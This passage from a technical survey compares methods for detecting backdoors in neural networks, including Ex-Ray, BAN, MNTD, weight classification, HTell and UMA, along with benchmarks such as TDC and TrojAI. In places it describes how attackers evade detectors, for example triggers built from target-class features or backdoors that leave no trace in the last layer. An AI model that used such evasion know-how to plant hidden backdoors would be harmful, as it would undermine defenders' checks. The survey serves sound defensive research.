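The gain in the last row comes from removing false alarms, but in the other three rows most or all of it comes from catching more backdoors, which is surprising for a filter. This happens because Ex-Ray replaces the test of mask size, which misses large triggers like these. The scanner can then keep large patterns as candidates for Ex-Ray to filter.

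ABS also performed poorly on these attacks. Its accuracy was 58–70% on composite backdoors over five datasets and 55–68% on reflections, even with the best possible size limit for each test. With Ex-Ray, accuracy rose to 83–88% on composite backdoors and 80–85% on reflections.

On networks from TrojAI, the IARPA programme, Ex-Ray filtered out false positives but also some correct detections. On the second round's patch triggers, with a generous size limit, ABS caught 92% of the backdoored networks but flagged 39% of the clean ones. Ex-Ray cut the false positive rate to 3%, but the share of backdoored networks caught fell to 72%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed backdoor would do. On the hidden test networks, which also included filter triggers, Ex-Ray raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. It added 95 seconds per network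 to the 337 that ABS needed.

The defender has to choose a size limit for the scanner's search without knowing which attack to expect. Liu and colleagues set the limit at half the image for composite triggers, a quarter for reflections and an eighth for warping and input-specific triggers. The choice made little difference on patch triggers, where accuracy changed by about three percentage points or less between limits of 900 and 1,600 pixels.

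An attacker could also build the trigger from features of the target class, so that Ex-Ray classifies it as a natural feature. Liu and colleagues tested this with pieces of a dog picture. ABS with Ex-Ray detected every backdoored network when the piece was small, but only half of them at the largest size. A piece that large already made clean networks classify 70% of images as "dog", so the attacker gained fairly little from planting a backdoor.

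### Pruning as a repair

Pruning means deleting neurons or filters from a trained network, usually to make it smaller and faster. It can also remove a backdoor if the backdoor depends on units that clean images barely activate. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), the defender first prunes the network and then fine-tunes it by briefly training it further on clean images.

Against attacks with a fixed target class, this method reduced the attack success rate to zero in most cases, even when the attacker anticipated the pruning. It did less well against a traffic-sign backdoor that aimed only to produce some wrong answer, where the success rate fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker expected pruning. Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, reports that this kind of pruning can also quickly reduce accuracy on clean images.

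Fine-Pruning doesn't show whether a network had a backdoor. A defender without the trigger sees only a change in clean accuracy, and pruning also lowers the accuracy of clean networks. To use pruning as a test, the defender needs to know how the drop in accuracy differs between clean and backdoored networks.

### Pruning as a test

In *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Majurski (2021) of the US standards institute NIST tried to learn that difference from examples. For the TrojAI competition, they wanted a simple baseline that would run on an ordinary processor.

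Their method prunes convolutional filters, the small grids of weights that a network slides across an image to find features. It usually ranks the filters in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. It then makes several copies of the network and prunes a different group of filters from every layer in each copy. With five copies, for example, it might prune the lowest-ranked fifth of each layer's filters in the first copy, the next fifth in the second, and so on. Pruning a filter can mean deleting it, setting its weights to zero, or only limiting how far they lie from their mean.

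The method then measures each copy's accuracy on a small number of clean images, often just ten. This turns every network into a list of 5 to 15 accuracies A₁, A₂, …, and a linear regression converts the list into a score:

b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + …

Bajcsy and Majurski fitted the coefficients to networks labelled 0 for clean and 1 for backdoored, and rounded the score to the nearer label. They need the labels because a network that loses 20 points of accuracy when its strongest filters are removed might be clean or backdoored, and only a comparison with known cases can show which is more likely. The best settings also differed between architectures. A defender would therefore need labelled networks that resemble the suspicious one, which makes this a learned detector as much as a pruning method.

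The method's accuracy was 69.73% on the 1,000 networks of round 1 and 82.41% on the 1,104 networks of round 2, compared with 50% for guessing. It took under 60 seconds per network on average. In round 2, false positives and false negatives each made up about 9% of all networks. Half of the networks were clean, so the method flagged about 18% of the clean ones.

The round 2 result is probably too optimistic. That round had 22 architectures, with only about 50 networks for each, and the regression usually used 15 accuracies as inputs. Bajcsy and Majurski chose the best of up to 20 pruning configurations per architecture and describe no separate set of test networks. Even if the 15 accuracies carried no information, a regression fitted to 50 networks would label about three quarters of those 50 correctly, and choosing the best configuration would push the figure higher. For round 1, with about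 330 networks per architecture, the same rough calculation gives less than 60%. The round 1 score of 69.73%, though lower, is therefore better evidence that pruning reveals something about backdoors.

### BAN: disturbing all the neurons at once

A defender can also disturb neurons without deleting any. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports that backdoored networks are unusually sensitive to this. When a defender changes the neurons in the most damaging way, these networks tend to classify even clean images as the target class.

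*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a detector that needs no labelled networks. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers with a fixed limit (0.3 for CIFAR-10). An optimiser chooses these numbers to make the network's loss on clean images as large as possible. In a clean network, the resulting mistakes spread over many classes. They tend to concentrate in the target class if the network is backdoored, because activating the shortcut to that class is often the easiest way to cause mistakes.

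The result varied a lot between runs, so Xu and colleagues added a second step based on trigger inversion in feature space. It searches for a mask m over the features z that enter the network's last layer, by minimising

loss(m·z) − loss((1 − m)·z) + λ|m|.

The first two terms select features that are enough to classify clean images correctly and without which the network cannot do so. The last term keeps the mask small. BAN then runs clean images through the disturbed network using only the features outside the mask, where a backdoor should have more influence. If the predictions concentrate on one class, BAN reports a backdoor. In a test on a simple four-layer network, the backdoored version assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, compared with 419 for the clean version.

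The main tests used CIFAR-10, three architectures and five attacks, including patch, blended, warping and input-specific triggers. BAN detected 290 of the 300 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 60 clean ones, for an accuracy of 97.22%. Neural Cleanse reached 60.56% on the same networks and missed every input-specific trigger. An improved version of BTI-DBF, a detector that inverts triggers in feature space, reached 86.39%. BAN also detected all 20 networks with a source-specific backdoor, none of which Neural Cleanse detected.

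BAN is relatively fast because it doesn't search each class separately. On a standard CIFAR-10 network it took 56 seconds, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF. With 200 ImageNet classes it took 1,133 seconds, compared with 5,793 for BTI-DBF. It also made no mistakes on the larger datasets, though each setting had only ten networks.

These are the best detection results among the neuron-level methods described here, but they depend on manually chosen settings. Xu and colleagues limited the noise to 0.3 for small images and 0.1 for ImageNet. The penalty λ needs more careful tuning. In their CIFAR-10 example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the mask size from 7,898 to 597 (out of a possible 8,192), and they used 0.75. A defender can at least check the mask size without knowing whether there is a backdoor. Xu and colleagues report accuracy at their chosen settings but not AUC-ROC, so it isn't clear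 how far apart the clean and backdoored scores are.

The same noise also helps repair the network. After ordinary fine-tuning, a patch trigger still worked on 88% of images and a blended trigger on nearly all of them. When Xu and colleagues trained the network to answer correctly despite the noise, these rates dropped to 2% and 4%, while clean accuracy fell by one to two percentage points.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) uses a related idea to repair backdoored models. The method learns a mask that prunes the parts of the network responsible for the backdoor. It also tests the inverse mask, which prunes the parts responsible for the normal task and leaves the backdoor exposed. The method partly aims to narrow the gap between pruning and fine-tuning, which suggests that pruning alone was still the weaker repair.

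### Removing neurons and removing a class

None of these methods removes a whole class. A single filter may help the network recognise cats, dogs and deer, so pruning it slightly weakens recognition of all three but probably leaves each recognisable. BAN's mask separates the features the network needs for its normal answers from the rest, but for all classes together.

Model ablation starts with a class, such as "airplane". UMA removes what the network has learned about the appearance of airplanes, wherever in the weights it is stored. After that, a picture of a wing should no longer be enough for the network to classify the image as an airplane.

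## Benchmarks made of thousands of trained networks

A backdoor detector gives one verdict per network, so its test set has to consist of networks. Running ten thousand images through one backdoored network still gives only one test case. The number of networks limits what a good result can show. For example, BAN flagged none of its 60 clean networks, but a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean networks would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. With 500 clean networks, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.6% to have that same chance of raising no false alarms.

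Collections of this size take a lot of resources to build. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), who trained 3,460 networks for *Odyssey*, point out that every item has to be a trained model that performs well. They discarded backdoored networks whose accuracy on clean images differed noticeably from a clean network's, for example by 2%. The clean and backdoored networks should also be alike in every way except the backdoor. If the backdoored networks were trained for longer, a detector could score well by recognising the extra training.

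### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition (TDC) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The competition's detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them with backdoors, divided equally into training, validation and test splits. The networks covered four image datasets in equal numbers: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The architectures ranged from five-layer networks for MNIST to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, for GTSRB.

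Half of the backdoors used patch triggers and half used blended ones. Each patch was a block of random black and white pixels with its own size and position, and each blended trigger was random noise over the whole image. Every backdoor was all-to-one. The organisers trained the backdoored networks to resemble clean ones, which made them harder to detect.

Two other tracks used separate sets of 2,000 networks, all of them backdoored. In one, contestants had to name the target class. In the other, they had to mark where the patch trigger was. The table gives every result as a percentage, so an AUC of 50% is chance:

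| Task and measure | Best team | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUC-ROC) | 99.98% | 73.7% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Target class (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Trigger location (overlap with the true mask) | 28.4% | 6.6% | 5.5% | not tested |
| Detection, final round (AUC-ROC) | 100% | 60.3% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

The organisers used MNTD, a learned detector, as a baseline along with Neural Cleanse and ABS. The test split had 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 clean-backdoored pairs. The winning detector rated the clean network as more likely to be backdoored in only about 50 of those pairs.

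Finding the trigger was much harder. The overlap is the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area that at least one covers. Two masks of equal size score 28.4% if they share about 44% of their area. So the best contestants could nearly always tell that a network had a backdoor and which class it targeted, but had only a rough idea of where the patch was.

Overlap can be low even when the detector works, because a backdoored network may also respond to patterns that nobody planted, as in the original tests of Neural Cleanse. But Mazeika and colleagues trained the TDC networks to ignore patterns other than the planted one, so most of the shortfall here is probably a failure to reconstruct the trigger.

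For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 networks to classify digits and backdoored half of them with an attack that one of the competing teams had designed to evade detectors. MNTD and ABS did no better than chance, but two teams separated the groups perfectly and a third had an AUC of 99.7%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find. That conclusion is reasonable, although this round covered only small networks trained on MNIST.

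### How the winning detectors worked

The team Exness won the detection track by training simple regression models on summary statistics of each layer's weights, joined into one list per network. This worked well on MNIST and both CIFAR datasets. Exness also used trigger inversion. The team IUB, which had one of the perfect scores in the final round, treated the raw weights as a long sequence of measurements and fed them into a deep classifier designed for time series.

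Most winning entries used different methods for different datasets and architectures. The 99.98% score therefore probably comes from several specialised detectors, and it doesn't show that any one of them would work on all four datasets.

The winners could also train their detectors on 1,000 labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks, whereas Neural Cleanse and ABS use such examples only for some tuning of their settings. But this can't explain the whole gap, because MNTD is also trained on labelled networks and scored below Neural Cleanse. Exness and IUB probably also benefited from using the networks' weights, whereas MNTD uses only their outputs.

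The winning detectors may have learned to recognise a trace of the backdoor itself or some other by-product of how the organisers trained the backdoored networks, and it is hard to know which. Mazeika and colleagues think the results suggest that planting a backdoor without changing the weights a lot may be difficult, which would help defenders.

### MNTD: learning from a network's answers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced MNTD, or Meta Neural Trojan Detection, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. The defender needs only the suspicious network's outputs, not its weights, but must train many other networks for the same task, called shadow models. Some are clean, and the rest have backdoors with randomly chosen triggers, target classes and poisoning rates. This variety should help MNTD detect a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

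MNTD runs each shadow model f on a set of k query images and joins the outputs into one list:

R(f) = [f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)].

With ten queries and ten classes, the list has 100 numbers. A small network called the meta-classifier turns the list into a score for how likely f is to be backdoored.

Random queries would be a poor choice, because clean and backdoored networks behave similarly on most inputs. MNTD therefore adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier's parameters θ together to minimise

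Σᵢ L(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ),

where bᵢ is 1 if shadow model i is backdoored and 0 if it is clean, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The optimiser can follow the gradient back through the shadow models to the pixels of the queries, and so find inputs on which the two kinds of network give different answers. To check a suspicious network, the defender runs it on the finished queries and passes the outputs to the meta-classifier.

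In the main experiments, the defender had only 2% as many images as the full training set, and trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. The shadow models were poor classifiers; on CIFAR-10 the clean ones were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean networks under test. MNTD, the detector trained on them, still had an AUC above 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.92 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10, and averaged 0.97 over all tasks, including speech and text. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse scored 0.90 to 0.92 on MNIST but only 0.54 to 0.57 on CIFAR-10.

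Training on backdoored shadow models made MNTD much better at detection. A version trained only on clean ones had an AUC of at most 0.74 on the image tasks. But the shadow models and the test networks had similar triggers, mostly random pixels in a patch or over the whole image. Xu and colleagues report that MNTD also generalised well to attacks it had not seen in training. Familiar triggers don't guarantee good detection, though, since MNTD did much worse on the TDC networks, whose triggers were also random pixels.

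### Linear classification of weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried something even simpler than the TDC winners. They treated every weight as a separate feature and used logistic regression to estimate the probability p that a network is backdoored:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b)).

Here T is the list of the network's weights, and the regression learns the coefficients w and b from labelled networks.

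A network may have tens of millions of weights, but the defender may have only about a hundred labelled networks, so the method has to discard most of the weights. It first finds the 25 weight tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the layers) that best separate clean from backdoored networks. It then measures how well each weight in these tensors would work alone as a detector, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with an AUC of 0.8, because the regression can give it a negative coefficient.

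Networks trained from random starting weights are also hard to compare position by position, because the weight in position 5,000, for example, has a different role in each network. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each tensor by value. The regression then compares, say, the 5,000th smallest weight in each network, which doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

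They tested this on the labelled TDC networks, using 90% for training and 10% for testing in repeated trials:

| TDC networks | AUC-ROC without sorting | AUC-ROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting can also make detection worse when all the networks started from the same pre-trained network. Each position then probably has a similar role in every network, and sorting destroys that information. On TrojAI residual networks of this kind, sorting reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. For such networks, the method instead subtracts the weights of the shared starting network, which leaves only the changes made by later training.

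It isn't clear what the regression picks up. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights in TrojAI networks predicted backdoors no better than guessing, although one might expect a backdoored network to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. When they gave a classifier the size of each tensor separately, it was right 64% of the time, so the sizes do contain some information about backdoors.

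Unlike trigger inversion, MNTD and linear weight classification need labelled networks that resemble the suspicious one. Linear classification generally needs about 50 with the same architecture. MNTD gave good results with as few as 256 shadow models, but the defender has to train all of them and decide which attacks to include. This is practical for a company that checks many similar networks, but much less so for someone who has downloaded a single network with an unusual architecture. However, linear classification needs no images and doesn't have to run the network, while inversion usually needs clean images and a long search.

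### TrojAI and its hidden test networks

TrojAI, the IARPA programme that supplied many of the networks in earlier experiments, was much larger than the TDC. According to Reese and colleagues, its test team trained 19,264 networks, about half of them backdoored. Many were for tasks other than image classification, such as language processing and reinforcement learning. The five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers had 6,479 networks. The first four each had at least 1,000 public training networks and between 100 and 288 hidden test networks, and the fifth, in 2022, had 288 training networks and 216 test networks.

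TDC contestants could download the test networks without their labels, but TrojAI contestants never received the test networks. Instead, they packaged their detectors as software containers and sent them to the US standards institute NIST, which ran them on machines without internet access. This prevented teams from adjusting a detector by hand for each network or having people do the detection. Experimental research code also had to run unattended on NIST's machines, and the organisers provided a separate test server for debugging.

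The programme scored detectors by AUC and cross-entropy. The cross-entropy for one network is −ln q, where q is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, and the score is the average over all networks. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In one reinforcement-learning round, Huster and colleagues' detector ranked the networks well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering 50% every time.

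Trigger inversion did well in the early image rounds, where both K-Arm and ABS with Ex-Ray reached AUCs of about 0.90 on the hidden networks. An AUC of 0.90 measured on 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences between such scores mean very little.

Linear weight classification did even better in the 2022 image round, with an AUC of 0.99 compared with 0.96 for the best rival. In later rounds the organisers planted backdoors in pre-trained networks, which changed the weights only slightly. This probably helped, since Reese and colleagues say it made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods based on weights. Over the whole programme, weight analysis worked best on smaller networks with labelled examples available, and was much less effective on large, complex architectures.

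### When a detector overfits its training networks

A learned detector can overfit its training networks, just as an image classifier can overfit its training images. It may learn features of those networks' particular triggers or training settings and then fail on networks made differently. To measure this, NIST's system also ran official submissions on the public training networks. A detector that does much better on those than on the hidden test networks has probably overfitted. Most rounds also had a third set of networks, separate from the public leaderboard's set. This is useful because a team that keeps adjusting its detector to improve its leaderboard score can overfit the hidden test set too.

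The clearest failure came in round 13, which used object-detection networks, which find and label several objects in one image. The test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. Huster and colleagues' detector fell to an AUC of 0.52. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, far worse than always answering 50%, so it was often confident and wrong. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion and reached 0.93. Inversion has an advantage here because it examines the suspicious network directly and depends less on how closely that network resembles earlier examples. But one successful entry isn't enough to show that inversion is reliable under such changes.

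Smaller changes hurt detection less. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. When they trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without. With sorting, the detector must have learned something that the two triggers have in common.

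Reese and colleagues also found that techniques that worked on one type of network, such as image classifiers, often failed on another, such as language models. Teams could sometimes reuse the general approach, but adapting it took a lot of work.

### Detection in a minute or a millisecond

Large collections of networks have also made it easier to test detectors for speed. In the Rayan AI Contest, hosted by Sharif University of Technology in Iran, detectors had one minute per network. They could use the network and a set of clean images equal to 1% of the training set, but had no information about the attack. The winner's accuracy was 79%, and the tenth-place team's was 65%.

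*No Trust Issues Here*, published in December 2025, describes the runner-up's detector. The team started from MM-BD, an existing detector that was about 60% accurate on the task. Their version runs clean images through the first part of the network and then, for each class, adjusts the resulting activations to make the network as confident as possible in that class. In a backdoored network, the target class should reach an unusually high confidence. The detector fits an exponential distribution to all the class scores except the highest, and flags the network if the highest has a p-value below 0.08 under that distribution. The team tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and chose the exponential because it best separated clean from backdoored networks.

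Converting an accuracy into an AUC requires knowing how the scores are distributed. As a rough guide, if half the networks were backdoored and the scores of both groups followed normal curves of equal width, an accuracy of 79% at the best threshold would correspond to an AUC of about 0.87.

Two detectors published in May 2026 are much faster, because they examine only the last part of the network. There, a network typically computes the score of class i as

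zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ,

where h is the list of features extracted from the image, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for that class. For a backdoor to work, the target class must have the highest score on triggered images. Training often achieves this partly by changing the target's weights or bias in ways that make them stand out.

DFBScanner, from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, reads these numbers without running the network. It computes up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight, the size of the bias and how far each value lies from those of other classes. It averages the selected statistics into one score per class and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean networks. If the two profiles differ too much, it reports a backdoor.

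Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced HTell in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. It replaces h with random numbers and records the probability the network assigns to each class. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space assigned to the target class, so random points fall into it more often. HTell flags the network if the response for one class is above a threshold.

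Both papers use MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. These are the results on their full benchmarks:

| Detector | Backdoored / clean networks | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | 4,320 / 382 | 97.22% | 4.19% | 1.05 ms |
| HTell | 4,850 / 426 | 99.03% | 2.11% | 12.69 ms |

The DFBScanner abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.95%, but this comes from a sample of the benchmark in which DFBScanner flagged 2 of 210 clean networks. On the full set, it flagged 16 of 382, including 14 of the 172 outside the sample (about 8%).

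Neither paper reports an AUC for these tests, but the error rates give a lower limit. HTell scored 99.03% of backdoored networks above the threshold and 97.89% of clean ones below it. The backdoored network therefore scores higher in at least 0.9903 × 0.9789, or about 97%, of all pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, so the AUC is at least about 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.93 for DFBScanner. Both detectors use different thresholds for different architectures, so these limits apply only if each score is measured relative to the threshold for that network's architecture.

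Neither detector needs images to check a network, but both need networks labelled as clean or backdoored to choose their settings. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, and HTell used 85 and 485. These networks had the same architectures as the test networks and similar attacks. DFBScanner still caught 88% to 100% of backdoors on each dataset when its settings were chosen using only half of the attacks, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on being set up with the same attack it has to detect.

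An attacker who knows that a detector examines only the last part of the network can avoid leaving traces there. When Yu and colleagues tested this, HTell caught only 11% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 5% of the traffic-sign ones. Moving the test one block earlier in the network restored detection to about 90%, though an attacker could presumably adapt to that too.

Neural Cleanse did much worse on the smaller sample of DFBScanner's benchmark. It caught all the backdoored MNIST networks, which only had patch triggers, but between 53% and 70% on the other datasets, and it flagged 13% to 18% of the clean networks there. (The paper gives an overall figure of 45%, which can't be right, since it is lower than the result for every individual dataset.)

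### Why AUCs from different collections can't be ranked

These detectors can't be reliably ranked by their AUCs, which are 0.9998 for the TDC winner, 0.99 for linear weight classification, 0.97 for MNTD and about 0.90 for K-Arm. An AUC describes a detector on a particular collection of networks, and changing the collection can reverse the order. MNTD's AUC was between 0.07 and 0.38 higher than Neural Cleanse's on the image networks that Xu and colleagues trained, but 0.10 lower on the TDC networks. Even within Xu and colleagues' tests, the AUC of Neural Cleanse ranged from 0.54 on one image task to 0.97 on a speech task.

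A detector's AUC can differ between benchmarks partly because the backdoors differ. Every backdoor in the TDC was all-to-one, which suits a detector that looks for a single easy target. Edraki and colleagues used 47 trigger patterns as well as colour filters, and some of their backdoors send different classes to different targets. They also describe a public collection made for another learned detector, Universal Litmus Patterns, in which every network has the same architecture and every backdoor affects only one source class. A detector built for all-to-one backdoors could have a high AUC on the TDC networks and a low one on that collection.

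The clean networks matter as much as the backdoored ones, because every pair in the AUC includes one of each. A clean network is much more likely to outscore a backdoored one under Neural Cleanse if it has a small universal adversarial perturbation. A collection with few such clean networks will give Neural Cleanse a higher AUC, even if the backdoors are identical.

Detectors also get different amounts of data and time. The TDC winners had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, while the Rayan contestants had a minute and some clean images. A large difference between their scores could come from the contest rules as much as from the methods.

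Finally, the result depends on how researchers combine datasets. Suppose a detector scores clean MNIST networks 1 and backdoored ones 2, and clean CIFAR-10 networks 3 and backdoored ones 4. Its AUC is 1 on each dataset, so the average is also 1. But if the researchers pool all the networks, the backdoored MNIST networks score below the clean CIFAR-10 ones. With equal numbers of each kind, a quarter of the pairs of one clean and one backdoored network are then in the wrong order, and the AUC is 0.75.

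## How UMA removes a class before searching for a trigger

A trigger search on a clean class often returns features of the class itself, such as a wing-like pattern for "airplane". Zhao and colleagues designed the detector UMA (Unlearning-based Model Ablation) to prevent this. It changes a copy of the network until the copy no longer recognises airplanes, then searches the copy for a pattern that still produces the answer "airplane". If a small pattern still works, it probably relies on something other than airplane features, most likely a planted backdoor.

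UMA's name refers to ablation studies, in which researchers remove part of a system to learn what it contributed. Nobody has a reliable way to locate the airplane features among millions of weights, so Zhao and colleagues remove the network's ability to recognise the class and treat this as an approximation of deleting the features themselves.

The argument assumes that universal adversarial perturbations come mostly from class features. In support, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that traces adversarial patterns to features of the training data, but note that other researchers attribute the patterns to the curvature of the network's decision boundaries. If a clean network has a shortcut to "airplane" that doesn't depend on anything it learned from airplane pictures, UMA may find it and report a backdoor.

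UMA makes a separate ablated copy of the model for every class and searches each copy for a trigger. It then tries the recovered patterns on a clean network and compares the classes using an anomaly index.

### Unlearning one class

Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of particular data from a trained network. They are usually used for privacy, such as when a company has to delete someone's photographs and doesn't want to train a new network each time. UMA applies unlearning to all the images of one class.

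Let zₖ(x) be the logit of class k for image x, which is the raw score that the network computes before it converts the scores into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues first compute lₖ, the average of zₖ(x) over images of all the other classes. This number is usually low, because those images don't show class k. They then adjust the copy's weights to minimise

Σₖ |z′ₖ(x) − lₖ| + Σₒ ℓ(y, z′(x)) + β · Σₒ ‖z′(x) − z(x)‖.

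Here Σₖ sums over the images of class k and Σₒ over the images of the other classes. The logits are z for the original network and z′ for the copy, y is the image's correct label, and ℓ is the cross-entropy.

The sum over class k is the forgetting term. It lowers the "airplane" score on pictures of airplanes to the level that pictures of cats or trucks would typically get, and penalises lowering it further. This limit matters because a backdoor works by raising the same score, and a network that has learned to make it as low as possible might no longer respond to the trigger.

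The cross-entropy sum is an accuracy term that keeps the copy correct on the other classes. The last sum is a stricter matching term that keeps every logit on those images, including the logit of class k, close to its original value.

An invented example shows what the matching term adds. Suppose the last layer computes the "airplane" score as 10a + 12t − 2, where a measures airplane features and t measures the features of a planted trigger. A cat picture gets a score of 7 for "cat", so the network classifies it as an airplane only if its "airplane" score is higher than that. The copy could forget airplanes by setting the coefficient of a to zero, or it could simply subtract 10 from the "airplane" score of every image:

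| Image | Original "airplane" score | Airplane features removed | 10 subtracted everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (a = 1) | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Cat | −2 | −2 | −12 |
| Cat with a wing-like pattern (a = 1) | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Cat with the planted trigger (t = 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cat with a trigger that shares airplane features (a = 0.5, t = 0.5) | 9 | 4 | −1 |

Both changes make the copy forget airplanes, and neither causes any errors on cats, so the forgetting and accuracy terms don't favour keeping the backdoor. But subtracting 10 everywhere destroys it, since the triggered cat's "airplane" score drops to 0. The matching term penalises this change, because it moves the "airplane" score of an ordinary cat from −2 to −12. Removing only the airplane features leaves ordinary cats alone, keeps the planted trigger working and disables the wing-like pattern, as UMA intends. (The last row is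 a case where UMA fails.)

The matching term can also be too strict. Airplanes and birds share some features, so a change that lowers the "airplane" score on airplanes will probably shift some scores on birds too. Zhao and colleagues found that the term sometimes stopped the unlearning from converging, so they usually give it a weight β of 1/N, where N is the number of classes.

The UMA paper doesn't explain why it sets β, the weight on the matching term, to 1/N, but this roughly balances the two sums. With ten classes and 100 images of each, the forgetting term adds up 100 values and the matching term adds up 900, which a weight of 1/10 makes count like 90. With 100 classes, the matching term adds up 9,900 values, which a weight of 1/100 makes count like 99. If β is much smaller than 1/N, the copy can drift and damage the backdoor. If it is much larger, the copy may never forget the class.

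Zhao and colleagues also freeze the first 40% to 50% of the network's layers, so unlearning changes only the later ones. This limits the total change to the weights. It may also keep unlearning from damaging the backdoor along with the class, because early layers tend to detect edges, textures and simple shapes, which triggered and clean images probably share.

Measurements in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* support this choice for most triggers. The paper compares the internal features of triggered images with those of clean images from the target class. In the fifth layer of a network with a one-pixel trigger, the similarity was 0.40, almost as high as the 0.42 between clean target-class images. In the 17th layer, it was 0.27, compared with 0.71 between the clean images. Unlearning in later layers is therefore much more likely to remove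 the class without also removing the backdoor. The separation was weaker for an input-specific trigger, at 0.58 compared with 0.74 in the 17th layer.

### Whether the backdoor survives

Zhao and colleagues ideally want a copy of the model that never recognises clean images of class k but assigns triggered images to k as often as possible. The defender can check the first half directly. But without the trigger, nothing in the loss measures whether the backdoor still works, so the defender can only limit how much the copy changes and hope that the backdoor survives.

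Removing the target class can also remove the backdoor, because the two share an output. *InstantForget* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored networks, warns that a bad unlearning method can reduce the attack success rate to zero by destroying the target class. In a repair, this would look like success unless someone also checked accuracy on the target class, while in UMA it would remove the evidence needed to find the trigger.

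Other experiments suggest that backdoors often survive gentle unlearning. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, fine-tuned backdoored networks on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. They tried 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 0.0001, accuracy on clean images fell by about 50 percentage points, while the attack success rate hardly changed. At ten times that rate, both fell to almost zero. So unlearning damages the normal task first, but it also removes the backdoor if it is too strong.

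UMA's unlearning could be riskier than Xie and colleagues' approach, which weakened all the classes together and kept about half of the accuracy. UMA leaves most classes alone but tries to remove one completely, and when that class is the true target, its score is the one the backdoor has to raise.

In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) made networks unlearn all their classes almost completely. Their method increases the network's loss on a small set of clean images (500 were enough for CIFAR-10), up to a limit that stops the loss from exploding. Across ten attacks, including warping and input-specific triggers, clean accuracy during the first rounds of unlearning averaged about 8% of the attack success rate. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors survive because attackers design them to be independent of the normal task, so that accuracy on clean images doesn't suffer.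 They also note that the backdoor and the normal task may share some weights.

A backdoored network that has unlearned its normal task tends to assign every image to the target class. Li and colleagues therefore treat the most frequently predicted class as the suspected target and run Neural Cleanse only on that class, while UMA has to unlearn and search each class separately. UMA's advantage is that the network still recognizes the other classes, so a pattern has to overcome a correct and fairly confident prediction. In a network that has unlearned everything, many patterns could probably change the output.

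Zhao and colleagues suspect that ablation does more damage in networks with few classes. Forgetting one class removes about 1/N of what a network has learned, which is a tenth for CIFAR-10 but only 1/43 for the traffic signs. (The next sentence of their paper has it the other way round, with a smaller N causing less damage. This is presumably a slip, since it contradicts both the suspicion and the arithmetic.)

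### What remains of the class

UMA also fails if unlearning removes too little. Research on unlearning shows that a network can stop naming a class while keeping nearly everything it learned about it. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested this with a linear probe, which is a new last layer that they trained on the unlearned network's internal features. If the probe recognises the forgotten class, the features are still there. These are some of their results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class:

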